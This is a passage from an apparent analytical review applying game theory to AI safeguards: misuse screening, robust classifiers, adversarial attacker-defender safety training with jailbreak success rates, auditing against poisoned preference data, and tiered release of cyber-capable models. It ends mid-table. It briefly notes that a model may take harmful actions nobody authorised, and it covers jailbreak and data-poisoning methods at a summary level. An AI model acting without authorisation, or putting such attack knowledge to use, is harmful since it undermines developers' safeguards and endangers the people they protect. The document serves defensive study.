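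They add that a maximin player needs to know only its own payoffs, whereas a player looking for an equilibrium must also know its opponent's. In the screening game, the equilibrium screening rate depends entirely on the attacker's gain and penalty, the figures the company is least likely to know. If the company believes the penalty is 90 when it is 30, it screens 10 per cent of applications. An attack then gains the attacker 6 on average, so every applicant attacks and the company loses 90.5 per application, whereas it would lose only 5 if it always screened. A cautious company should therefore use the equilibrium to understand what drives attacks, but should not cut its screening to the equilibrium rate without good evidence about the attackers' payoffs.

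### When a robust classifier is worth its cost

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, apply similar reasoning to image classifiers. Adversarial training makes a classifier more accurate on attacked pictures but less accurate on ordinary ones. In one well-known case, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Most researchers test a defence on only ordinary pictures or only attacked ones, not on a mix of the two.

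In their game, the defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and a robust one, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. The attacker controls at most a fixed share of the inputs. The defender gains from each correct label and loses from each mistake, and both classifiers cost the same to run. If the attacker uses its whole share, the robust classifier gives more correct labels only when that share exceeds

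Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob),

where Δacc is the accuracy that the robust classifier loses on ordinary inputs and Δrob is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. For example, suppose the ordinary classifier labels 95 per cent of ordinary pictures and 5 per cent of attacked ones correctly, while the robust classifier manages 87 and 45 per cent. The threshold is 8 / (8 + 40), or about 17 per cent.

The attacker has a threshold too. An attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds

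(cost of an attack + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure).

In the example, attacks succeed 95 per cent of the time against the ordinary classifier and 55 per cent against the robust one. The two thresholds together determine how often a rational defender uses the robust classifier:

| Success rate the attacker needs | Attacker controls less than 17% of inputs | Attacker controls more than 17% |
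|---|---|---|
| Below 55% | never | always |
| Between 55% and 95% | never | sometimes |
| Above 95% | never | never |

With a reward of 10, a penalty of 30 and no cost per attack, the attacker needs to succeed 75 per cent of the time to break even. If the attacker controls more than 17 per cent of the inputs, the defender uses each classifier half the time, which makes the attacker's average success rate exactly 75 per cent. The attacker then attacks just often enough to make 17 per cent of all inputs adversarial.

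Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such mixed equilibria matter much in practice, because a small change in either side's strategy makes the other side switch to a pure one. They also think that attackers usually go unpunished and lose little when an attack fails, so they will attack whenever they can. The defender's best choice then depends on the share of inputs the attacker controls. They calculate from published accuracy figures that the defender should keep the ordinary classifier if this share is below about 17 per cent for one set of models and about 10 per cent for another. They consider shares as low as 1 per cent realistic, which would make the ordinary classifier the rational choice even against an attacker who always attacks.

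This conclusion relies on their assumption that a mistake on an attacked input does no more harm than any other mistake. The assumption is reasonable for sorting holiday photographs but not for screening requests for dangerous information. If a mistake on an attacked input does k times as much harm, the threshold becomes Δacc / (Δacc + kΔrob). With k = 100, the threshold in the example falls from 17 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so a defender facing attacks on 1 per cent of inputs should use the robust classifier. Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge that readers may object to the assumption and leave unequal harms to future work.

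### AdvGame

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train language models as an attacker and a defender whose aims are not exact opposites. Self-RedTeam, described in the previous section, uses one model for both roles and sets most of the attacker's reward by reversing the defender's. Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is neither zero-sum nor symmetric. The two roles have different jobs, and a model that has learned to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. The paper's method, AdvGame, therefore trains a separate model for each role.

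They object that opposite payoffs make the attacker's task too easy. If a prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender fails, so a zero-sum attacker succeeds even though nobody has obtained anything harmful. The table uses simplified scores to show the difference for a harmful request.

| Defender's response | Defender | Attacker with opposite payoff | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
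| Safe, relevant alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a request is harmful, an attacker whose payoff is the opposite of the defender's gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, whereas AdvGame's attacker gains only from the harmful answer. When a request is harmless, the defender gains by helping and the attacker gains if the defender avoids the request. The attacker therefore tries to make the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, and harmless requests for harmful ones.

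In each round of training, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways and the defender writes two responses to each version. A judge model picks the better response to each version. It then compares the two rewrites from the attacker's point of view, taking those better responses into account. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request loses to one that preserves it. Training makes each model more likely to produce its winning outputs and less likely to produce its losing ones, while keeping it close to its starting point. Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are more reliable at comparing two answers than at assigning scores. They also generate the training examples with running averages of the models, which change more slowly than the models do.

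The paper shows that the game has a unique equilibrium if the best response to each prompt does not depend on how the attacker behaves. But that argument implicitly assumes the defender knows whether the original request was harmful, while a real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best response depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for each.

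The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows show the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other rows, which show the percentage of harmless requests answered, accuracy on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and scores on Arena-Hard (a test of following instructions).

| Test | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
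|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| XSTest, harmless | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
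| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

Qwen resisted attacks much better when trained with AdvGame than with Self-RedTeam, and it lost little usefulness. Llama kept its general abilities under AdvGame, but attacks from the DAN collection still succeeded 42 per cent of the time, more often than under Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance with harmless requests as slight. That is fair for Qwen, but Llama's refusal rate on WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking harmless requests rose from 1.2 to 30.1 per cent.

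They also tested the models against three attack methods that adapt to the model they target. Two of the methods write readable prompts. These succeeded 45 and 49 per cent of the time against the original Qwen model, and 7 and 10 per cent of the time against AdvGame's version. The third method adds unreadable text, which the training did not cover. It succeeded 25 per cent of the time against AdvGame's Qwen model and 23 per cent against Self-RedTeam's.

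These results don't show that the new payoffs caused the improvement, because AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several other ways. The effects are easier to separate with a version that has the new payoffs and separate models but uses a different training algorithm and scores instead of comparisons. The figures are for Qwen.

| Version | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks |
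|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| New payoffs and separate models, trained on scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame without training the attacker to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Changing the payoffs and separating the models together account for over half of the improvement on WildJailbreak but less than a fifth on the other two tests. The rest comes from how the models learn. When Paulus and colleagues generated training examples with the current models instead of the running averages, harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent. Leaving the attacker untrained had a far smaller effect. None of these versions changes only the attacker's payoffs, so the argument about gibberish is plausible but untested.

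### The zero-sum model as a conservative bound

A company can still treat the game as zero-sum when it knows that the attacker's payoffs are not the opposite of its own. The calculation then gives the company's maximin guarantee. If the company plays its maximin strategy, no attacker limited to the attacks in the table can push its expected payoff below that guarantee. This holds whatever the attacker's gains, costs or rationality, so the company doesn't need to estimate them. Every Nash equilibrium also gives the company at least its guarantee, since it could otherwise gain by switching to the maximin strategy.

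Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, use the model this way for a chatbot that cannot tell whether a user means harm. Their program uses a language model to estimate how helpful and how risky each of several possible answers is. It then solves a game that rewards helpfulness and penalises risk above a chosen limit, with a safe but uninformative answer always available. Across five models and three sets of questions, the method matched or beat the other ways of choosing an answer in 11 of 15 comparisons.

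This method's limit on extra risk applies to a random mixture of answers, but the program always returns the most probable answer in the mixture. Suppose the limit is 1 and the mixture gives a risky answer, with extra risk 1.5, two thirds of the time and the safe answer otherwise. The mixture's average extra risk meets the limit, but the program returns the risky answer every time. The risk estimates may also be wrong, in which case even the mixture could exceed the limit.

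A zero-sum calculation is conservative only if the table includes all of the company's losses, including refused harmless requests and the expense of running the safeguards. If the table contained only block rates, the best policy would be to block every request.

Even a correct bound can be far too low, because it allows for attacks that would also hurt the attacker. Ismail gives an example by adding a third option for each player to the game with equilibrium payoffs of 3 and 4. A player who uses the new option always gets 0, and the opponent gets slightly less than 0 unless it uses the new option too. The best payoff each player can guarantee falls from 3 or 4 to 0, and only the new option guarantees it. The original equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because neither player would give up 3 or 4 to get 0. A company that plans for every attack that could hurt it, including those no attacker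 would want to make, may likewise reject a policy that would work well.

The bound also leaves out the benefit of deterrence. In the screening game, the zero-sum solution is to screen every application whether the penalty is 30 or 90, so the company cannot use it to decide whether stronger legal action or identity checks would be worth paying for. For the same reason, comparing policies by their bounds can rank them wrongly. Suppose the company can choose between always screening, which costs 5 and catches 80 per cent of attacks, and a lockdown, which costs 10 and stops every attack. The bounds on their losses are 25 and 10, so the lockdown is better in the zero-sum model. But an attacker who expects screening and fears the penalty of 30 will stay away, and then screening costs only 5. Screening is better if fewer than one applicant in four would attack regardless of the penalty.

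## When the defender moves first and the attacker watches

In the screening game, the company expects to lose 5 per application, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. But a company normally sets up its safeguards before attackers arrive, and attackers can study them before acting. Game theorists model this order as a Stackelberg game, in which one side (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the standard example of two firms that compete on quantity. The firm that can commit to its output first may do much better than if both chose at once.

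### What the company gains by committing

Suppose the company announces that it will screen a share s of applications, and applicants believe it. An attack is then worth 10(1 − s) − 30s, or 10 − 40s, which is negative whenever s is above 25 per cent. At 26 per cent an attacker would lose 0.4 on average, so it does not attack. The company loses only the cost of screening, 0.26 × 5 = 1.3, which approaches 1.25 as the rate falls towards 25 per cent.

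The company screens at almost exactly the Nash equilibrium rate of 25 per cent, yet it loses about a quarter as much. In the Nash equilibrium, attacks have to continue at a rate of 5 per cent, because otherwise the company would stop screening. A committed company keeps screening even when nobody attacks, so the attack rate can fall to zero. With commitment, heavier penalties also reduce the company's loss. If the penalty rises from 30 to 90, a screening rate just above 10 per cent is enough to deter attacks, and the loss falls to about 0.5, whereas without commitment it stayed at 5.

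At exactly 25 per cent the attacker is indifferent, and the company loses 1.25 if the attacker stays away but 76.25 if it attacks. The usual solution, called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, settles such ties in the leader's favour. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define it by three conditions:

1. The leader makes the best commitment it can, given how the follower will respond.
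2. The follower gives a best response to every possible commitment.
3. When several responses are equally good for the follower, it picks the one that is best for the leader.

The third condition is less generous than it sounds, because the leader can usually get the same effect by changing its strategy slightly, as the company does by screening 26 per cent. Without the condition, a best commitment may not exist. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which a leader that expects ties to go against it can get as close as it likes to a certain payoff but never reach it. The screening game has the same feature, since 25.1 per cent is better than 26 and 25.01 is better still.

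To find the defender's best commitment, we take each response the attacker could make, find the defender's best strategy among those that make that response optimal for the attacker, and keep the best result. Attacking is a best response if the company screens at most 25 per cent of applications, and the company's smallest possible loss is then 76.25. Staying away is a best response if it screens 25 per cent or more, and the smallest possible loss is then 1.25. Each search for a strategy is a linear program, so the method is fast when all the options fit in a table. Conitzer points out that nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium when the players' payoffs are not opposite.

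A leader that commits to a mixture does at least as well as in its best Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its strategy from that equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove a general version of this result in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. A leader that commits to a single option can do worse than in equilibrium, as *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) notes. With the three filters, for instance, the best single option is C, which guarantees 55 per cent, while the equilibrium value is 60 per cent.

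### Committing to a dominated option

Commitment can make it worthwhile to choose an option that another option dominates. Conitzer illustrates this with the following game, in which the leader chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down in either column. If both sides choose at once, the leader therefore plays Up, the follower plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to play Down 51 per cent of the time and Up the rest. Right is still the follower's better reply, and the leader now averages 2.49.

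In the first section, the company could reject any filter that another filter dominated. That rule is safe if the company's and the attacker's payoffs are opposite, or if the choice of filter doesn't affect which attacks arrive. A company that hopes to deter attackers, or to steer them towards less harmful attacks, has to compare each policy together with the response it provokes.

The company therefore needs to estimate what attackers gain and lose, and mistakes can lead to large losses. If the attacker gains 12 from a successful attack instead of 10, attacks are worthwhile at any screening rate below about 28.6 per cent. A company that screens 26 per cent would then lose 75.3 per application. If it screened 50 per cent, it would lose only 2.5 and would deter any attacker who gains less than 30, so the company should stay well above the calculated threshold.

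### When Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide

In a zero-sum game, the company gains nothing by committing to a mixture, because the best mixture to commit to is the maximin strategy, which is also its Nash strategy. Commitment helps in the screening game because an attacker who stays away gives up nothing and spares the company a large loss. That can't happen in a zero-sum game, where anything that spares the company a loss lowers the attacker's payoff by the same amount.

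Korzhyk and colleagues study security games, in which the two kinds of strategy often coincide even though one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. The defender has too few guards, or other resources, to protect every target. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard covers it. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, though not necessarily by the same amount. A guard may have to cover several targets together, such as the outward and return flights of one trip.

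In a security game, the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is provably also a Nash strategy if the attacker can attack only one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The defender can then use the same strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The defender also doesn't need to guess which Nash equilibrium the attacker is playing, because any of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

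One of their examples shows why the condition on groups matters. A single guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and nobody would attack 3 or 4. An attack on target 1 hurts the defender much less than an attack on target 2. If the guard always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2. If the guard spends half the time on targets 3 and 4, target 1 becomes as attractive to the attacker as target 2, and the defender gets 9.5. This works only if the attacker sees the commitment. In simultaneous play, the defender would gain by moving the guard back to targets 1 and 2.

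When the attacker can hit two targets, the defender's best strategy to commit to may differ from its Nash equilibrium strategy, even if each guard covers only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while unprotected and 10 if it is protected. For targets 2 and 3, the loss is 3 each if unprotected and nothing if protected. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender leaves target 1 unprotected because protecting it would reduce the loss from an attack by only 1. The attacker always hits target 1 and one of the other two, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. If the defender instead commits to covering target 1 two thirds of the time, the other two targets become at least as attractive, the attacker hits those, and the defender loses 5 on average.

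Korzhyk and colleagues also tested 1,000 random ten-target games for each combination of settings. When the attacker could hit only one target but guards had to cover groups of targets, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed much more often.

However, random payoffs may not resemble real ones, and Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) show in *GUARD* that random payoffs make the defender's task unrealistically easy. If every payoff is a random number between 0 and 1, a leader with ten options can expect about 0.91 just by committing to the best single option. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how often the strategies differ in practice. For AI services, the theoretical condition may matter more, since someone who misuses a chat assistant can easily try for several kinds of harmful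 output at once.

### Seeing the probabilities and seeing the draw

A follower in a Stackelberg game sees the leader's probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. If the attacker also sees the outcome, the company's expected payoff is a weighted average of each option's payoff when the attacker knows it is in use. Lin and colleagues point out that this average cannot exceed the payoff from the best single option.

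The even mixture of A and B then blocks only 35 per cent of attacks, as with the permanent split of accounts in the first section, while filter C alone blocks 55 per cent. In the screening game, an attacker who can tell in advance which applications the company will screen attacks through the others.

| Attacker sees | Half A, half B: blocked | C alone: blocked | Screen 26%: loss | Screen all: loss |
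|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 60% | 55% | 1.3 | 5 |
| The draw | 35% | 55% | 75.3 | 5 |

Both comparisons reverse when attackers can see which filter was drawn. The even mixture can lose to C even if only some attackers can see this. If they account for a share v of attacks, the mixture blocks 60 − 25v per cent of all attacks, so it beats C only when v is below one fifth.

A company that randomises can therefore publish the screening rate, but it has to hide the result of each draw. In the screening game it should publish the rate, because applicants who don't know it may not be deterred. Hiding the draw can be hard if the filters differ in speed or refusal wording, or if the company asks only screened applicants for extra documents.

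### Airports, flights and ports

The best-known applications of Stackelberg games are in physical security. Police at Los Angeles airport used a system called ARMOR to randomise both the checkpoints on roads to the terminals and the choice of terminals for dog teams to patrol. The US Federal Air Marshals Service used another system, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. ARMOR meets Korzhyk and colleagues' condition on groups, because each checkpoint or dog team covers one target. IRIS does not, because marshals must fly tours that return them to their starting point. The US Coast Guard has used a related system to plan its patrols.

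The payoffs in these games represent how much each terminal, flight or port matters to each side. Korzhyk and colleagues, who cite work on estimating both sides' preferences, say that the deployed games are not zero-sum. An attacker may, for example, care about an attack's cost or propaganda value, which matter little to the defender. Krever and colleagues report that algorithm developers still largely can't get the target values used in practice, although they can reconstruct the patrol routes from maps. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the chosen probabilities were right. For their own test games, Krever and colleagues used substitutes such as the census population around each piece of infrastructure.

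The evidence of benefit is also limited. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) says that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, citing two benefit-cost studies from 2020. Milind Tambe, a co-author, helped to develop the airport and air marshal systems, so he is well informed but not independent. A financial saving also doesn't show that attacks fell. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that several years without one reveal little about whether randomised patrols deterred anyone. Several agencies adopted these systems, which is better evidence that the schedules were practical than that they prevented attacks.

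### A proposal for AI safety

Kim and colleagues propose using security games at three stages of an AI system's life. They report no experiments or deployed system, and they call for researchers to build test environments.

The first use is auditing training data. Companies pay people to compare a model's answers and then train it on their preferences. Some may deliberately give corrupted answers, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of the comparisons can noticeably change a model's output. The company would commit in advance to a random auditing policy that concentrates on the most influential examples and the most suspicious contributors. To set the payoffs, it would have to estimate how much harm each corrupted example causes, despite noisy data, changing data sets and contributors who work together. Kim and colleagues name this as a key challenge, along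 with deciding how much attackers can learn about the audits.

They accept that real attackers will not know the whole auditing policy, but call the assumption of an observant attacker conservative because they think a policy that holds up when part of it leaks is likely to hold up under milder conditions. This is reasonable if the policy works by catching corrupted data, but it can fail if the policy works by deterrence, because attackers who don't know about the audits have no reason to stay away. In the screening game, an attacker who wrongly believes the company screens 10 per cent of applications will attack. If the true rate is 26 per cent, the company then loses 75.3 instead of 1.3.

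The second use is deciding where to send evaluators, who may be human experts or weaker models. Suppose an unreviewed failure causes a loss of 9 in medicine or 3 in coding, review prevents the loss, and the company has one team. If the team spends a share c of its time on medicine and the rest on coding, an attacker can cause an expected loss of 9(1 − c) in medicine or 3c in coding. The two are equal at c = 0.75, which limits the expected loss to 2.25. Reviewing only medicine would let the attacker cause a loss of 3 in coding.

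Kim and colleagues suggest that the adversary in this game could also stand for uncertainty about where failures occur. But accidental failures do not move to the area with less review. If accidents are equally likely in both areas, reviewing only medicine gives an average loss of 1.5, while the randomised schedule gives 2.25. Before adopting the game's solution, a company should therefore work out how much of its risk comes from people who look for gaps. Kim and colleagues name other difficulties, such as measuring rare but severe harm instead of average error, combining reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes, and learning how attackers behave from limited data. Many tasks also have several connected parts, which makes it unclear what should count as a target.

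The third use is assigning models to tasks. A company with several models would assign its more capable or reliable ones to the tasks where failure does the most harm, while accounting for attackers who look for tasks handled by weaker models. It would have to do this in real time and learn each model's risks while using it. The set of tasks is also open-ended, so the payoffs may change quickly. If the company assigns models at random, it also faces the problem of visible draws, because users may recognise a model from its answers.

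### Credible commitments

Conitzer stresses that stating a plan isn't enough if the leader would gain by abandoning it, so a commitment has to bind the company even when it would prefer to break it. Once attackers stay away from the screening game, the company could save about 1.3 per application by quietly ending the screening. Applicants who expect this will attack, and the game returns to its Nash equilibrium.

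An AI developer could make its promise more believable by letting an outside auditor check a random sample of applications. If the developer screens 26 per cent of applications, the auditor needs to sample about 7,400 for a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes the threshold of 25 per cent. If it screens 35 per cent, about 90 are enough. Screening well above the threshold therefore makes the policy easier to verify, and it also protects the developer against errors in its estimates of the attacker's payoffs. But the audit deters only attackers who hear about the result and trust it.

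Attackers may instead learn the rate by trying. Korzhyk and colleagues review a debate that began in 1995, when Bagwell questioned whether a leader still benefits from committing to a single option if followers observe it imperfectly. Later researchers found that the leader can keep its advantage by committing to a mixture. Commitment can therefore still help when observation is imperfect, although an attacker who has seen only a few screening decisions may badly misjudge the rate.

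While learning how often a company screens, attackers may also learn how to get past the screening. Publishing the rate helps deter attackers, but details of what the screeners look for can help someone design an attack that the screeners miss. A company can often publish the rate and let auditors test how well the screening works without publishing the methods.

### Patching after release

Stackelberg games usually end with the attacker's response, but a company that hosts its own AI model can change its safeguards afterwards. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated security game in which the defender keeps moving its protection between targets. The defender makes each choice by a fixed rule based on what both sides did in the previous round, and the attacker can observe that rule.

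The strong Stackelberg equilibrium of this repeated game becomes very hard to compute as the number of targets grows. Cheng and colleagues propose a simpler kind of rule that fixes a linear relation between the two sides' long-run average payoffs, whatever the attacker does. They prove that the best such rule can match the Stackelberg payoff in some cases. Their list of targets never changes, so the model covers moving known protections around but not repairing an unanticipated weakness.

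The speed of repairs can change which policy is best. Attack Z from the first section reduces the even mixture's block rate from 60 to 22.5 per cent, while C still blocks 50 per cent of it. Suppose that attackers find Z once a year and all use it until the company repairs its filters. For the rest of the year, the mixture blocks 60 per cent of attacks and C blocks 55 per cent. If repairs take a share w of the year, the mixture blocks 60 − 37.5w per cent over the whole year and C blocks 55 − 5w per cent. The mixture is better if w is below about 0.15, or eight weeks. With four such discoveries a year, the company would have to finish each repair within about two weeks for the mixture to remain better.

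A company that keeps C ready can switch to it as soon as it notices Z, so the time needed to detect the attack matters more than the time needed to repair the filters. An attacker who expects a quick response may save a new attack for when it can do the most harm, so the yearly average can understate the danger. Repairs may not last either, as new attacks on the patched versions of KataGo showed.

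The freedom to patch can also weaken a commitment, because a company could use it to weaken its screening overnight. One solution is to commit only to a minimum. The company could promise to screen at least 35 per cent of applications, have an auditor check this, and remain free to add screening or replace a broken filter.

None of this works once a company has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Anyone who runs a copy can study its safeguards for as long as they like and can see or repeat any random draw, so the single-draw value of a mixture doesn't apply. For such a release, the company should compare safeguards by their individual guarantees and give more weight to attacks found after release than it would for a hosted service.

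## Choosing a release policy when the kind of adversary is unknown

Before a company chooses filters, it has to decide who may use the model. It can choose open release and publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so anyone can run a copy. It can choose public release with safeguards, keeping the weights on its own servers but offering the model to everyone. It can choose tiered access and reserve the model, or only its most dangerous abilities, for users it has vetted. Or it can withhold the model from everyone outside the company.

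The company rarely knows which kind of adversary it will face. Unskilled misusers need the model for knowledge they lack. Well-resourced groups, such as criminal organisations or state agencies, can hire experts, test safeguards for months and set up a respectable-looking company. People who steal the model's weights run their copy without safeguards. The model itself may also take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Withholding the model from release does not remove this risk, because the company still runs it internally.

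### Tiered access in 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned a general release but at first limited advanced cyber work to a group of testers, which Fortune (2026) describes as "a handful of partners". It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

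OpenAI also varies the safeguards by user. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's own collection of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

Anthropic released one model in two forms on the same day, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but extra safeguards block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted individuals and organisations. At launch, only certain US organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic also sells Claude Security to all its enterprise customers, and this product restricts the task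 instead of the user by using Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs.

When Fable 5.1's filters flag a cyber request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic expects the public to get roughly the older model's cyber abilities. The safeguards withhold a lot of capability. In a test on known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 131.

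Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological risk refer to types of adversary. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background produce and use known weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2. The same model can therefore help one type of adversary much more than another.

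### Where the order of the policies changes

A company ranking release policies needs to count the attacks that defenders prevent with the model as well as the attacks it enables. For example, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used an early version, Mythos Preview, to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to the model, but a handful of outsiders also gained access on the day it was announced, partly through a contractor.

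One firm that Anthropic hired attacked Fable 5.1's public cyber safeguards for about 74 hours, using over 6,500 requests, and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it got one by combining Fable 5.1's answers with work from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models would do about as well on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 added little.

The table gives a plausible order of the policies for each adversary.

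| Adversary | Order, least harm first | Measured | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled misusers | Withhold, tiered, public with safeguards, open | Testers got no exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | Vetting keeps most of them out |
| Well-resourced groups | Withhold, public with safeguards, tiered, open | Outsiders reached a restricted model through a contractor | Infiltrating a vetted user is easier than beating public safeguards |
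| Thieves who succeed | Tiered, public with safeguards, then withhold or open | Defenders with early access fixed 271 flaws | A head start for defenders greatly reduces the harm |

Nobody has tried all four policies with the same model, so every ranking is a judgement, even where some evidence supports one step of it. Tiered access and public release swap places between the first two rows because a well-resourced group can more easily place someone inside a vetted organisation, where the safeguards are weaker. Withholding drops in the third row because a thief would have a powerful model that no outside defender has used. Withholding also makes theft less likely, since fewer people and machines handle the model, but the ranking doesn't reflect this because the third row covers only thefts that succeed.

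Open release does badly throughout the table, but the table omits its benefits to researchers and independent developers. The harm from open release also depends on what is already available. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of a model that could find the software flaw Log4Shell. That ability would have been dangerous in 2021, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the model would give an attacker nothing new. If a model is no stronger than those already available, the four policies may lead to nearly the same harm.

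### Bayesian games

A company that cannot identify its adversary may still be able to estimate how likely each kind is. John Harsanyi developed the theory of such situations, known as Bayesian games, in the 1960s. Each player has a type, which determines its payoffs and sometimes its options. A player knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the others' types. A player's strategy specifies what each of its types would do, and in equilibrium no type can gain by changing its own choice.

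In the screening game from earlier, the company loses 5 by screening and 100 from an unscreened attack. Suppose some applicants are determined attackers who ignore the penalty. The rest are opportunists with the original payoffs, who stay away if the company screens more than 25 per cent of applications. The company can't tell the two groups apart.

If 2 per cent of applicants are determined, the company still screens 25 per cent of applications, and opportunists attack about 3.1 per cent of the time. This brings the total attack rate to 5 per cent, where screening breaks even. If 10 per cent are determined, the company screens every application and the opportunists stay away. It loses 5 per application in both cases. Knowing the mix of types is more valuable to a company that can commit to a screening rate. If 2 per cent of applicants are determined, such a company can deter the opportunists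 by screening just over 25 per cent of applications, which reduces its loss to about 2.75 per application. If more than 5 per cent are determined, it should screen every application.

Estimating these shares is difficult. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. The bans are useful evidence of what each type looks like, but weaker evidence of how common each type is, because skilled attackers are more likely to escape detection. Suppose that unskilled misusers hold 95 per cent of the banned accounts and well-resourced groups hold 5 per cent, and that the company catches 80 per cent of the first type but only 10 per cent of the second. Well-resourced groups would then hold about 30 per cent of all misusing accounts, six times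 their share of the bans.

### Decision rules for the three filters

The choice between filters A, B and C depends on what the company is willing to assume. A blocks 90 per cent of attack X and 40 per cent of attack Y, B blocks 30 and 80 per cent, and C blocks 55 per cent of each. Suppose that one type of adversary always uses X and another always uses Y, and that the company assigns probability q to the first type. A Bayesian company picks the filter with the highest expected block rate, which is A when q is above 0.4 and B when it is below. The company therefore only needs to know which side of 0.4 q lies on. A mistake near the threshold lowers the expected block rate only a little. If q is really 0.5, choosing B instead of A lowers it by 10 percentage points.

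A company that can't assign probabilities to the kinds of adversary it may face can use the maximin rule, which picks the policy with the highest expected payoff against its worst-case adversary. If the company must choose a single filter, the rule selects C. If it may randomise, the rule selects A or B with equal probability.

The minimax regret rule also needs no probabilities. Regret is how much worse a policy does against an adversary than the best policy for that adversary. If the adversary uses X, the best filter is A, so the regrets are 0 for A, 60 for B and 35 for C. If it uses Y, the best is B, and the regrets are 40, 0 and 25. The rule minimises the largest regret, so among single filters it picks C.

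If the company sends a share p of requests to A and the rest to B, its regret is 60(1 − p) against X and 40p against Y. Both equal 24 at p = 0.6.

| Rule | Choice | Blocks X | Blocks Y | Largest regret |
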